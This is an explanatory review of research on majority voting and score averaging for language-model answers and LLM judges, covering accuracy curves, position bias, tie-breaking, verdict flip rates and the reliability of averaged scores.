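Both results can be true because the gains are larger than the losses. As with two-way verdicts, enough votes push accuracy on a problem towards 100% or zero, but with four options the right answer only has to be the most common one. Suppose ten problems have four options each. On seven of them, the right answer gets 20% of the responses and a wrong answer gets more. On the other three, the right answer leads with 45%. A single response is right 27.5% of the time on average. With unlimited votes, accuracy falls by 20 points on each of the seven problems and rises by 55 points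 on each of the other three, which brings the average to 30%.

Llama-3-8B's measured accuracy across all the problems rose by the equivalent of about eight problems, even though it fell on 130 of them. The average gain on the other 68 must therefore have been more than 1.9 times the average loss on the 130.

A user who cares about the total score should compare its rise of 2.7 or 4.0 points with the cost of generating 64 responses. The share of problems that lost accuracy is no reason for this user to reject voting, because a one-point loss and a 40-point loss add equally to that share. A single response would also have been wrong more often than right on nearly all of these problems. The share matters more to a user who needs particular hard problems solved, because voting will almost certainly fail on those that a single response only occasionally gets right.

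The rise in total accuracy is less well supported than the share of problems that lost accuracy. Bahuguna explored 47 problems first and reserved the other 151 to test predictions fixed in advance. On the 151, Qwen2.5-7B was right 31.8% of the time with or without voting, so its whole gain came from the 47, where a single response already scored about 42%. The share of problems that lost accuracy held up on the 151, at 60.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.6% for Llama-3-8B. Llama-3-8B is a weak test case, though, because guessing alone would score 25%.

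Bahuguna tried to repeat the experiment with three reasoning models, but could not get comparable results from commercial services on a small budget. Althoubi's data provide part of the missing comparison. With reasoning off, more than half of Qwen3-8B's responses were wrong on 47% of the same 198 questions, which puts a vote at risk of choosing a wrong answer. With reasoning on, the share of such questions fell to 34%.

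### Why confidence did not show where to vote

A user who could tell the two kinds of problem apart would vote only where voting helps. Choosing the best number of votes for each problem in hindsight would have raised accuracy to 48.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 44.0% for Llama-3-8B. Those figures are inflated because they use the same responses to choose the number of votes and to measure accuracy. Bahuguna estimates a realistic gain over one response of 10 to 12 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 11 to 14 for Llama-3-8B, and tested two rules, called gates, that might achieve it without knowing the right answers.

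The agreement gate drew eight responses per problem. If at least six gave the same answer, it returned that answer. Otherwise, it used the vote of 64 responses. Accuracy was 36.8% and 31.2% for the two models, each 0.1 points below voting with 64 responses every time. The gate was unlikely to change many outcomes, because an answer that wins six of eight votes will usually win a vote of 64 too. It used fewer responses, averaging 40 per problem for one model and 46 for the other. None of 22 variants improved accuracy by a meaningful amount.

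The entropy gate used the model's own probabilities. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads probability over the possible next tokens, so low entropy suggests confidence. When the average entropy of four responses was low, the gate returned their most common answer. Otherwise, it took the vote of 64 responses. On the 151 reserved problems, its accuracy was within 0.1 points of the full vote for both models. Average entropy was a poor measure of confidence in the answer because only one of the 602 tokens in a typical response was the answer letter, and the entropy of the others reflected how predictable the prose was.

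Bahuguna then looked at the model's confidence in the answer letter alone. Even when a response disagreed with the most common answer, the model typically gave its chosen letter odds of more than 700 million to one over the next-best letter. This is probably because the reasoning had settled the answer before the model wrote the letter. Within a single problem, the model was not detectably more confident in correct responses than in incorrect ones. Wang, Zhang and Choi saw a milder form of this near-certainty in AI judges, whose probabilities were spread less widely across the possible scores when they wrote an explanation first.

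Agreement predicted accuracy better in the original experiments. On GSM8K, Wang, Wei and colleagues found that accuracy rose with the share of responses that agreed, and they proposed treating low agreement as a warning sign. On GPQA Diamond, when at least three quarters of responses agreed, the shared answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% for Llama-3-8B. Bahuguna offers an explanation for why entropy failed, but not for why agreement did.

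Larger models can also agree on wrong answers. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed runs by 53 students, who drew 50 responses per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. In 77% of cases on GPQA Diamond, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's responses gave the same answer, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Ding shuffled the options and found that part of the agreement came from a preference for certain positions, the same bias that a position swap addresses in judges.

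Agreement was more informative on AIME, where the answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, than on GPQA Diamond. Its rank correlation with a correct majority was 0.31 to 0.59 on AIME and 0.20 to 0.38 on GPQA Diamond.

### Open answers and two-way verdicts

The range of possible answers also determines how far these results apply to judges. Suppose five responses to the bike-trip question give 25, 25, 40, 35 and 20. The right answer, 25, wins with two votes because the three wrong answers are all different. If a judge were choosing between only two verdicts, two right votes out of five would lose because the other three would all go to the same wrong verdict.

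The table shows how much this matters when a single sample is right 40% of the time. It breaks ties at random.

| Votes | Two-way verdict | Four options, wrong votes spread evenly | Open question, every wrong answer different |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 44.8% | 49.6% |
| 5 | 31.7% | 50.9% | 71.5% |
| 7 | 29.0% | 55.9% | 86.0% |

With five votes, the two-way verdict is correct only if at least three samples are right, which has a probability of 31.7%. On the open question, two right samples are enough, which raises the probability to 66.3%. Another 5.2 points come from cases where only one sample is right and a random five-way tie-break selects it.

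In practice, wrong answers sometimes match. Althoubi estimated the chance that two wrong responses to the same problem give the same answer. The figures below are for Qwen3-8B. The last row follows from there being only one possible wrong verdict, so any two wrong responses must match.

| Type of question | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, open answer | 14% | 26% |
| MATH-500, open answer | 38% | 51% |
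| MMLU-Pro, ten options | 60% | 75% |
| GPQA Diamond, four options | 65% | 77% |
| Two-way verdict without ties | 100% | 100% |

Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons, which covered two model sizes and five tests. At a given success rate, open questions therefore have a smaller advantage over two-way verdicts for reasoning models, though these models also make fewer errors.

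Voting can pick a wrong answer when the sampled answers are scattered. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) examined small models that answered each question five times. One of them, a Qwen model, gave an average of 3.8 different answers per question, and on 72% of questions the winning answer got at most two votes. Such narrow wins accounted for 80% to 90% of the cases in which voting did harm.

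The original experiments included some questions with only two possible answers, which most closely resemble a judge's choice. For PaLM-540B, voting raised accuracy by 6.3 points on StrategyQA, 4.2 on BoolQ and 7.2 on RTE. It removed between 16% and 34% of the errors on these tests, compared with 41% on GSM8K. The tests also differ in subject and difficulty, so the number of possible answers may explain only part of the gap.

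A published accuracy curve for open questions cannot be used as a curve for a judge without adjustment. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that the number of correct responses to an open question does not determine which answer wins. That number does determine the winner when a judge chooses between two verdicts. Someone with the original records can therefore count how often more than half of the responses were correct, which is the accuracy the vote would have had if all the wrong responses had agreed.

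That count is still a pessimistic guide to a judge's accuracy. A judge that guesses between two verdicts is right half the time, so success rates below one half should be less common in judging than in answering open questions.

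## How accuracy has changed with k in experiments on judges

Wang, Li and colleagues produced the first accuracy curve for a judge. They used the 80 questions of the Vicuna benchmark, which range from role play to coding and mathematics. Each question had one answer from ChatGPT and one from Vicuna-13B, a smaller open model. Three of the researchers independently marked every pair as a win, a tie or a loss, and the majority opinion became the reference label. ChatGPT and GPT-4 then judged the same pairs, writing an explanation and scoring each answer from 1 to 10.

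| Samples per pair | GPT-4 accuracy | Kappa | Cost | ChatGPT accuracy | Kappa | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.5% | 0.29 | $2.00 | 52.6% | 0.23 | $0.10 |
| 3, in one order | 58.7% | 0.30 | $3.19 | 53.2% | 0.24 | $0.17 |
| 6, in one order | 60.9% | 0.33 | $4.98 | 55.6% | 0.27 | $0.28 |
| 6, three in each order | 62.5% | 0.37 | $6.38 | 58.8% | 0.31 | $0.34 |

Accuracy rose at every step for both judges, but the steps are small. With 80 questions, one question is worth 1.25 points, so GPT-4's gain from one sample to three amounts to fewer than two questions and its gain from one to six to about three and a half. (Fractions are possible because, for the single-order rows, the researchers picked the order of the answers at random and averaged 100 such draws.)

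An accuracy near 60% on 80 questions has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points either way. The difference in accuracy between two values of *k* can be estimated more precisely, because both use the same questions, but a small difference could still be due to chance. Suppose that using six samples corrected four of GPT-4's answers and made none wrong. If the extra samples made no real difference, each of those four changes was equally likely to go either way, and all four would go the same way one time in eight. Any answers that became wrong would weaken the evidence further.

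The researchers ran single evaluations at temperature 0 and repeated ones at temperature 1, so part of the difference in accuracy between one sample and three may come from the change in temperature rather than the number of samples.

The three human annotators did better than either judge, matching the majority label on 71.7% of questions on average, with a kappa of 0.54. This comparison favours the humans, because each annotator's label counted towards the majority.

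### What *k* = 3 meant in the original advice

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) recommend *k* = 3 with each pair judged in both orders, which makes six evaluations per pair. The recommendation comes from a separate experiment in which ChatGPT judged every pair in both orders at *k* = 1, 3, 5 and 7, for totals of 2, 6, 10 and 14 evaluations per pair. Someone who takes three samples in a single order makes half as many evaluations as recommended and doesn't correct for position preference. The example command in the code that Wang, Li and colleagues released also combines *k* = 3 with a position swap.

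On this curve, accuracy and kappa rose at first, then levelled off or dipped slightly. The researchers chose three explanations because that number performed well with fairly little compute. Three is a reasonable default when compute is limited, but 80 questions are too few to tell whether it is better or worse than five or seven. The dip is also too small to show that extra samples made the judge worse, as they can under a majority vote.

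The same experiment compared temperatures of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4. ChatGPT agreed most closely with the human labels at 0.6 and 1.0. The researchers suggest that a low temperature makes the samples too alike for averaging to help, while a high one makes each evaluation worse. Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence again comes from 80 questions and one judge.

### Six samples in one order or in both

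Accuracy was higher when six samples were split across both orders than when all six used one order, by 1.6 points with GPT-4 and 3.2 points with ChatGPT. Those gains equal about one and two and a half questions, respectively, so the accuracy figures alone are weak evidence that swapping the order helps.

The size of the position preference is stronger evidence. When ChatGPT gave its scores before its explanation, swapping the order of the two answers changed its verdict on 66 of the 80 questions. With three samples and the explanation first, swapping them still changed the verdict on 28. ChatGPT favoured the second answer, while GPT-4 favoured the first.

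The preference matters most when the answers are close in quality. GPT-4 gave conflicting results mainly on pairs whose scores differed by a point or less. It did so on 37 of 80 questions when comparing Vicuna-13B with ChatGPT, but on only 4 when comparing Vicuna-13B with Alpaca-13B, a weaker model. ChatGPT was a less consistent judge and changed its verdict on 42 of the 80 Alpaca pairs.

A swap costs more than the same number of samples in one order. The GPT-4 costs in the table are consistent with about $1.40 for reading the 80 prompts once and $0.60 for each set of 80 written evaluations. Samples in one order share one reading of the prompt, but a swap requires a second, which raises the cost of six samples by 28%.

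Swapping the order also helped when ChatGPT named a winner instead of giving scores. Accuracy was 54.8% with three samples in one order and rose to 60.0% when three in the other order were added.

Wang, Li and colleagues also used the six verdicts to choose questions for people to check. They sent the 16 questions with the most divided verdicts to human annotators and kept the judge's verdict on the other 64. Accuracy rose from 62.5% to 73.8% with GPT-4 and from 58.8% to 71.3% with ChatGPT, while the costs rose to $23.10 and $18.30. The annotators appear to have been the same three people who set the reference labels. If so, their answers to the 16 questions matched the labels automatically, and the gain implies that GPT-4 had been wrong on nine of those questions and on 21 of the other 64. Disagreement among the verdicts was a useful sign of error, but most of GPT-4's errors were on questions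 where its verdicts were less divided.

### Up to eight samples on 1,753 items

Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, used a much larger test, made up of 1,753 items from the judge benchmark RewardBench 2. The items cover factual accuracy, relevance, mathematics, following exact instructions and safety. Each has one question and four answers, one of them correct. The judge sees one answer at a time, writes a short explanation and gives a score from 1 to 10. The evaluator averages *k* scores for each answer, so an item takes 4*k* evaluations. The judge is right on an item only if the correct answer has a higher average than each of the other three.

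They ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at temperature 1:

| Judge | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 3 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 5 | *k* = 6 | *k* = 7 | *k* = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 71.7% | 77.3% | 78.4% | 79.4% | 80.1% | 80.9% | 81.4% | 81.5% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 64.8% | 73.0% | 74.8% | 76.8% | 77.1% | 77.7% | 78.6% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 52.3% | 60.8% | 65.4% | 68.1% | 69.6% | 70.0% | 70.9% | 71.4% |

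Using eight samples raised accuracy by 9.8 percentage points for the full model, 14.4 for mini and 19.1 for nano. The smaller models gained more mainly because they made more errors to begin with. As a share of each model's errors, the gains are much closer, at 35%, 41% and 40%.

Three samples gave 68% to 69% of the eight-sample gain for every model, and five gave 85% to 91%. These shares would be lower if measured against the accuracy with unlimited samples, which the experiment did not measure. Mini's accuracy still rose by 0.6 points between the seventh and eighth samples. Each accuracy has a 95% margin of error of about two points, so the overall rise is well established, but the exact sizes of the later steps are uncertain.

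The second sample added 5.6 to 8.5 points. A second vote would have added nothing, but Lail and Markham averaged scores.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, a judge from a different developer, improved by a similar amount, from 72.3% with one sample to 82.7% with eight.

The cost of repeated samples depends on how the provider charges for them. Lail and Markham assume that it charges once for the prompt and then for each evaluation the judge writes, so eight GPT-5.4 samples cost 5.0 times as much as one. Eight mini samples cost 1.2 times as much as one GPT-5.4 sample and are 7.5 points more accurate. They are also more accurate than three GPT-5.4 samples, which reach 78.4% at about 2.1 times the cost of one. Eight nano samples are about as accurate as one GPT-5.4 sample and cost 0.4 times as much. If the provider charges for the full prompt every time, eight samples cost eight times as much as one, which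 weakens the case for taking many samples from a small model.

Repeated sampling helped even at temperature zero, where GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 72.5% with one sample to 77.1% with eight. Lail and Markham attribute the gain to small differences in computation that can change the output from one run to the next, and Ayyagari suggested a similar cause for flipped verdicts. GPT-5.4's gain from averaging grew with temperature, from 4.6 points at zero to 9.8 at 1, while its single-sample accuracy stayed between 71% and 73%.

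Lail and Markham obtained all of these results with the models' extended reasoning switched off, to isolate the effect of averaging. They warn that reasoning may itself reduce noise and so replace some of the gain, and they had not tested whether the gain persists at higher reasoning settings. Both work for Composo AI, an evaluation company, though they have published their code and the method doesn't require the company's products. They collected the data in a single run, so the margins of error don't account for day-to-day changes in the provider's service.

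### How much of the gain could come from broken ties

Ties for first place count as errors in this test, and they are common when each answer has a single whole-number score. GPT-5.4 had ties on 20.4% of items with one sample and on 4.5% with eight. An average of eight scores moves in steps of an eighth of a point, so two answers seldom end up exactly level. Subtracting correct verdicts and ties from 100% leaves the items on which a wrong answer came first outright:

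| Result for GPT-5.4 | 1 sample | 8 samples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer alone in first place | 71.7% | 81.5% | +9.8 |
| Tie | 20.4% | 4.5% | −15.9 |
| Wrong answer alone in first place | 7.9% | 14.0% | +6.1 |

Outright errors nearly doubled. Accuracy rose because more of the broken ties went to the correct answer than to a wrong one.

A coin flip can also break ties, without extra samples. It helps most when every tie is between the correct answer and one rival, because it then picks the correct answer half the time. If all ties were like this, accuracy would be 71.7 + 10.2 = 81.9% with one sample and 81.5 + 2.25 = 83.75% with eight. The gain from extra samples would shrink from 9.8 points to 1.85, so the treatment of ties would explain 81% of the original gain.

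That figure is an upper bound, not an estimate, and it assumes that the ties were of the same kind at both values of *k*. Some ties probably involved three or four answers, or only wrong ones, and choosing at random would get fewer of those right. If the ties that remained with eight samples were of a different kind, the bound could be higher. If none of them included the correct answer, which is the extreme case, choosing at random would give 81.9% with one sample and 81.5% with eight, and the whole gain would disappear.

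Averaging broke ties better than a coin flip would have. The net gain of 9.8 points is 62% of the 15.9-point drop in ties, whereas a coin flip would favour the correct answer at most half the time. The extra samples therefore revealed real preferences that a single whole-number score had hidden.

An evaluator who needs a unique winner and counts every tie as a failure can expect roughly the full gain, while one who already breaks ties at random, or whose judge must choose between two answers, can expect less. Much of the gain at temperature zero may also come from breaking ties, because one different score among eight is enough to separate two answers that would otherwise be tied.

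### Added criteria and routing by variance

Lail and Markham also tested cheaper ways to improve the judge and measured whether they still helped at *k* = 8. The most successful was adding one sentence to the prompt, written for the type of question. For mathematics, for example, they told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid and the final answer accurate. They finalized the sentences before collecting any data.

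| Prompt for GPT-5.4 | 1 sample | 8 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| With a criterion for the type of question | 74.7% | 83.6% |
| With an example of a poor answer and its score | 73.8% | 81.7% |

With eight samples, the added criterion still raised accuracy by 2.1 points at almost no extra cost. GPT-5.4 mini gained a similar 2.3 points and reached 81.5%, the same as the full model with the standard prompt, at about a quarter of the cost. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest accuracy in the study, 85.8%, with eight samples and the added criterion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is larger and more expensive, reached 83.4% in the same conditions.

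With one sample, the criterion's three-point gain in accuracy again matched a fall in ties, from 20.4% to 17.4%, while outright errors stayed at 7.9%. The effect also varied by subject and judge. GPT-5.4's single-sample accuracy on mathematics rose from 61.2% to 73.2%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's eight-sample accuracy on the same questions fell from 89.0% to 75.3%. An evaluator should therefore test a new criterion on the judge that will use it.

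Showing the judge a scored example raised accuracy by 0.7 to 2.1 points with one sample, depending on the example, but made almost no difference with eight. Lail and Markham suggest that the example mainly reduced variation in the scores, which averaging already does. A prompt that looks better in a single-sample test may therefore be no better once the evaluator averages several samples.

They also tried to save money by having mini score each answer eight times and using GPT-5.4 only when the variance among the eight scores was high. The variance only weakly predicted mini's errors. In a random pair of one item that mini judged correctly and one that it judged incorrectly, the variance was higher for the incorrect one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

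None of three schemes based on this signal was worth its cost:

- Replacing mini's score with GPT-5.4's whenever the variance passed a threshold did little until GPT-5.4 rescored nearly every answer. The winner depends on how four averages compare, and correcting one or two of them rarely changes it.
- Blending the two models' scores, with more weight on GPT-5.4 where mini varied more, reached 83.2% on all the data, including the items used to tune it. On about 340 items held back for testing, it reached 80.2%, below the 81.5% from eight GPT-5.4 samples alone, and it cost more.
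- Giving uncertain answers more GPT-5.4 samples, up to an average of two per answer, reached 74.9% at 1.6 times the cost of the single-sample baseline. Eight mini samples alone reached 79.2% at 1.2 times.

The two test-set figures have margins of error of more than four points, so the blend may be no worse than GPT-5.4 alone, but its extra cost is hard to justify without evidence that it is better.

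### Judges trained to reason before scoring

The judges above are general-purpose models that follow a prompt. Developers also train models specifically to write an evaluation and then give a score, often to provide feedback that another model learns from. Training a judge this way can change both how accurate one sample is and how much it helps to average several.

In *Generative Verifiers*, an early example, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Google's small Gemma models to check a solution to a mathematics problem step by step and then judge whether it was correct. The score was the probability the model assigned to "yes", averaged over 32 written checks by default. Earlier verifiers output a score without writing anything, so running them again gave the same number.

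One of their problems was to find what share of her working time a songwriter spent editing. The solution divided 90 minutes by 7.5 hours without converting the units. A direct-scoring verifier rated it 0.84 out of 1, while written checks gave it an average of 0.25. That average suggests that some of the checks missed the mistake, so a system that relied on one check could have accepted the solution.

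Zhang and colleagues measured how often the verifier picked a correct solution from several candidates, so their results depend on the number of candidates as well as the number of checks. On grade-school arithmetic, performance rose with the number of checks for all three model sizes, and averaging two checks beat a single check written with the most probable tokens. On college mathematics with 32 candidates, the direct-scoring verifier picked a correct solution for 53.0% of problems. The trained judge beat that with one check and reached 56.1% with 32 checks, so the other 31 checks added at most about three percentage points.

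*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained for a wider range of questions. The judge first writes its own principles for the question, then critiques the answers and scores each from 1 to 10. Reinforcement learning rewarded the judge when its scores put the best answer first. Each answer's final score is the sum of its scores over *k* samples, which ranks the answers in the same order as averaging would.

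They compared it with other judges built on the same 27-billion-parameter model. The figures are averages over several benchmarks:

| Judge | 1 sample | 8 samples | 32 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the better of two answers | 67.0% | 67.6% | |
| Writes a critique, then a separate component outputs a score | 68.5% | 68.8% | |
| DeepSeek's judge before reinforcement learning | 67.8% | 69.3% | |
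| DeepSeek's judge | 67.9% | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| DeepSeek's judge, with a second model filtering the samples | | 72.0% | 72.8% |

Reinforcement learning barely changed the accuracy of one sample, but it raised the benefit of taking eight samples from 1.5 points to 2.7. The judge that writes a critique before a separate component assigns the score gained only 0.3 points. Different explanations help only if they lead to different scores, and Liu and colleagues report that this judge's scores hardly varied, although its critiques varied a great deal.

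About three quarters of the 2.7-point gain from eight samples only made up for the accuracy lost by sampling at temperature 0.5. DeepSeek's judge did best in a single run when it always chose the most probable token, scoring 69.9%. One sample at temperature 0.5 scored two points lower. Compared with the 69.9%, eight samples gained 0.7 points and 32 gained 1.1. GPT-5.4 lost less than a point when Lail and Markham raised its temperature from zero to 1, so the size of this loss depends on the judge.

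The gain over the best single run also varied across benchmarks. With 32 samples, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on RewardBench (from 86.0% to 88.5%), by 0.6 points on each of two others, and not at all on a fourth. The four accuracies with 32 samples average 70.8%, which is below the 71.0% in the table. That discrepancy is about half the reported gain of 0.4 points from 24 further samples.

The gains in this experiment are hard to compare with those on RewardBench 2 for two reasons. The researchers broke ties at random, so a single sample still got credit for some ties. They also shuffled the answers before each sample, so eight samples average over several orders as well as several explanations. Part of the gain may therefore come from cancelling out the judge's preference for answers in certain positions.

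The second model in the last row of the table had learned to recognise sound critiques, and the evaluator kept only the half of the samples that this model rated highest. With eight samples filtered this way, the judge was a full point more accurate than with 32 unfiltered ones.

### Judges whose samples hardly differ

Averaging scores has produced the largest published gains. A judge that chooses between two verdicts has less to gain, as the first row of the DeepSeek comparison and more recent experiments suggest.

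In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) found that majority voting made judges more reliable, with diminishing returns. The judges had to decide whether an AI agent's work met a specific requirement. The benchmark has 2,458 such checks on research reports and records of coding sessions. Two groups of people labelled every check independently, agreed on 90.4% of them and then settled the rest.

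The best judges had little room to improve on this benchmark. Peng and colleagues used balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on requirements the work met and on requirements it did not meet. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.7% on the research reports, and the human annotators averaged 94.5% against the final labels. On the coding sessions, GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% and the humans averaged 90.5%.

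In repeated checks of this kind, reading the coding session accounts for most of the cost of a short verdict, because a session averages 49,400 tokens. Five votes cost about five times as much as one if the provider charges for every reading, but only slightly more than one if it charges for reading the session only once.

Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) give the clearest example of accuracy barely changing with k, in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. They sampled judges at temperature 0.7 and took majority votes on LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, was right on 46.3% of pairs with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight pairs. The true gain may be smaller, because the one-vote figure equals the model's result in a separate run at temperature 0.1.

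Majority votes changed little because the votes were almost always the same. Yang and colleagues measured this with a correlation, written *ρ*, between the errors of different samples across the test set. With *p* as the accuracy of one sample, the chance that one of two samples is right and the other wrong is

$$2p(1-p)(1-\rho)$$

For the Qwen3 models on LLMBar, *ρ* was between 0.944 and 0.972. At Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy, two samples with *ρ* in that range would disagree on only 1.4% to 2.8% of pairs, so voting can change very few verdicts.

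This correlation is consistent with Bay and Yearick's finding that repeated attempts at the same problem are nearly independent, because *ρ* also reflects differences in success rate between items. *ρ* approaches 1 when a judge is almost always right on some items and almost always wrong on the rest, even if every sample is drawn independently.

Yang and colleagues also tested how well *ρ* accounts for the accuracy of a vote. They assumed that success rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on *p* and *ρ*. The typical error of the predicted accuracy was 0.8 points on LLMBar and 0.4 on PandaLM, another set of paired answers. Assuming the same success rate for every pair gave typical errors of 7.8 and 9.3 points. Under that assumption, the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B would fall to 43.1% with five votes, but it rose slightly. Because they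 estimated *ρ* from the votes they were predicting, the small errors show that the model fits the data, but not that it would predict votes on new items equally well.

MiniMax's larger models had lower correlations on LLMBar, between 0.664 and 0.706, but extra votes still improved their accuracy only a little. Changing the order of the answers affected the verdicts much more than repeating the prompt. When Yang and colleagues swapped the two answers, Qwen3-1.7B changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, more than ten times the share on which two samples in the same order would disagree. For a judge like this, a second evaluation provides far more information if the order of the answers is reversed.

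## How many repeats a verdict needs before it settles

Some users need a verdict that would stay the same if they ran the evaluation again. For example, a team that uses a judge to test each new version of a product needs to know that a changed verdict reflects a change in the product. People who use individual verdicts to label training data or flag answers for review also need them to be repeatable. The number of samples needed for a repeatable verdict can be very different from the number needed for an accurate one.

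### Measuring how often a verdict changes

If the most common verdict on an item appears $n_{\max}$ times in *N* repeats, the item's flip rate is

$$f = 1 - \frac{n_{\max}}{N}$$

Suppose a judge compares the same two answers 50 times and prefers Answer 1 in 40 of them. The other 10 runs give a flip rate $f$ of 20%. The chance that two runs give different verdicts is higher, because either run could be the one that prefers Answer 2. For a two-way verdict, that chance is $2f(1-f)$, or 32% here.

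The flip rate is easy to confuse with the chance that two runs differ. Yagubyan found an average flip rate of 13.6% across two judges and concluded that about one evaluation in seven would change on a rerun, but the flip rates for individual questions imply that two runs would differ about 18% of the time.

In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero, judging each pair in both orders. Between one run and the next, 21.2% of the outcomes changed, although the overall score moved by only about a point. Most of these changes were into or out of a tie, and the winner reversed on 2.0% of prompts. Close calls were the least stable. Where a separate run had found no difference between the answers, 43.4% of outcomes changed, compared with about 5% where it had found a large difference.

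A third measure is the chance that a vote of *k* samples matches the verdict of a much larger vote, which stands in for the verdict the judge would reach with unlimited samples. With one sample, this chance is $1-f$. For a larger odd *k* and a two-way verdict, it follows from the earlier formula for a correct majority, with $1-f$ in place of *q*:

| Flip rate | Chance that two runs differ | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
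|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 7.7% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 18.0% | 1 | 3 |
| 25% | 37.5% | 7 | 9 |
| 40% | 48.0% | 41 | 67 |
| 46% | 49.7% | about 255 | about 420 |

At a flip rate of 25%, nine votes are enough to match the long-run verdict 95% of the time, but two separate evaluations of nine votes each would still disagree about 9% of the time.

### Fifty repeats of 29 comparisons

Yagubyan estimated this curve from the temperature-1 experiment described earlier, in which GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini judged each pair 50 times. For every *k* up to 50, he simulated 500 random draws of *k* verdicts and recorded how often the majority of a draw matched the majority of all 50. A single verdict matched 86.6% of the time.

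| Questions | Average flip rate | Votes for a 90% match | Votes for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 13.6% | 3 | 11 |
| 14 stable questions | 2.9% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 unstable questions | 23.6% | 15 | More than 50 |

The average of 11 votes is more than the stable questions need and far too few for the unstable ones. Even the figure of 3 votes for stable questions looks too high, since a flip rate of 2.9% means that one vote should match about 97% of the time. The paper's abstract can also mislead, because it gives 15 votes for a 95% match on high-variance questions, while the detailed results give 15 for a 90% match.

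The simulation must have drawn votes with replacement, because otherwise 50 votes would always match the 50-vote verdict. Each set of 50 therefore behaved like a new evaluation. On the unstable questions, even an evaluator who collected 50 new votes per question would get a different verdict more than 5% of the time.

A few nearly even splits cause much of the difficulty. GPT-4o-mini had a flip rate of 46% on two questions, meaning its votes split 27 to 23. If that split reflects its true rates, the majority would need about 420 votes to match the judge's more frequent answer 95% of the time. Few users would benefit from knowing which answer such a judge picks slightly more often, and reporting the pair as undecided takes fewer votes. Yagubyan suggests flagging questions with a flip rate above 20% as uncertain.

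These numbers may not apply to other evaluations. The answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so an evaluation with clearer winners should need fewer votes. There were only 29 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o-mini's average flip rate is wide, from 7.7% to 19.4%. Both judges are small OpenAI models, and GPT-4o-mini wrote one of the two answers in every pair.

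The main prompt also asked for a label alone, so the votes were not evidence chains. On a subset of ten questions, telling the judge to think step by step in a second prompt generally made verdicts less consistent. Yorke found a larger difference. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes changed on a rerun, depending on the instructions, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned only a label. Part of that stability came from more ties, which rose from 18.5% to 43.5% of verdicts under the standard criteria when the judge gave only a label. The label-only prompt also left out several other instructions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. Still, a judge that explains itself may need more votes than Yagubyan's curve suggests.

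The number of votes needed also depends on temperature. Yagubyan recommends at least ten votes at temperature zero, but bases that number on the curve measured at temperature 1. At temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini flipped so rarely that a single vote would usually be enough. Elsewhere in the paper, Yagubyan recommends three to five votes at temperature zero, which fits the data better. Individual questions can still be much less stable than the average. GPT-4.1-mini flipped on 7 of the 29 questions at temperature zero, and its flip rate on one of them was 50%.

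### The reliability of an average score

For scores, the usual measure of repeatability is reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from lasting differences between items rather than from noise. Let $\tau^2$ be the variance of the judge's long-run average scores across items and $\sigma^2$ the variance of a single score around its item's average. The reliability of one score is

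$$r_1 = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + \sigma^2}$$

For an average of *k* scores, the noise variance is $\sigma^2/k$, as before, and $\tau^2$ is unchanged. Rearranging gives the Spearman-Brown formula, which dates from 1910:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r_1}{1 + (k-1)\,r_1}$$

Yagubyan measured single-score reliabilities of 0.575 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.774 for GPT-4.1-mini. The formula predicts these values for averages:

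| Scores averaged | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.575 | 0.774 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

The formula can also be solved for the number of scores that a target reliability *r* requires:

$$k = \frac{r\,(1-r_1)}{r_1\,(1-r)}$$

To reach 0.90, GPT-4o-mini needs seven scores and GPT-4.1-mini three. To reach 0.95, they need about 14 and 6.

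Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula on human ratings of how similar two words are. They collected 13 ratings for each of 353 word pairs, then did the same again. Single ratings had a reliability of 0.574, almost the same as that of GPT-4o-mini's scores. Averages of 13 had a reliability of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. In a stricter test, they estimated $r_1$ from only two ratings per pair, and the predictions still followed the measured curve closely. They note that the formula applies to means and say they know of no equivalent for majority votes.

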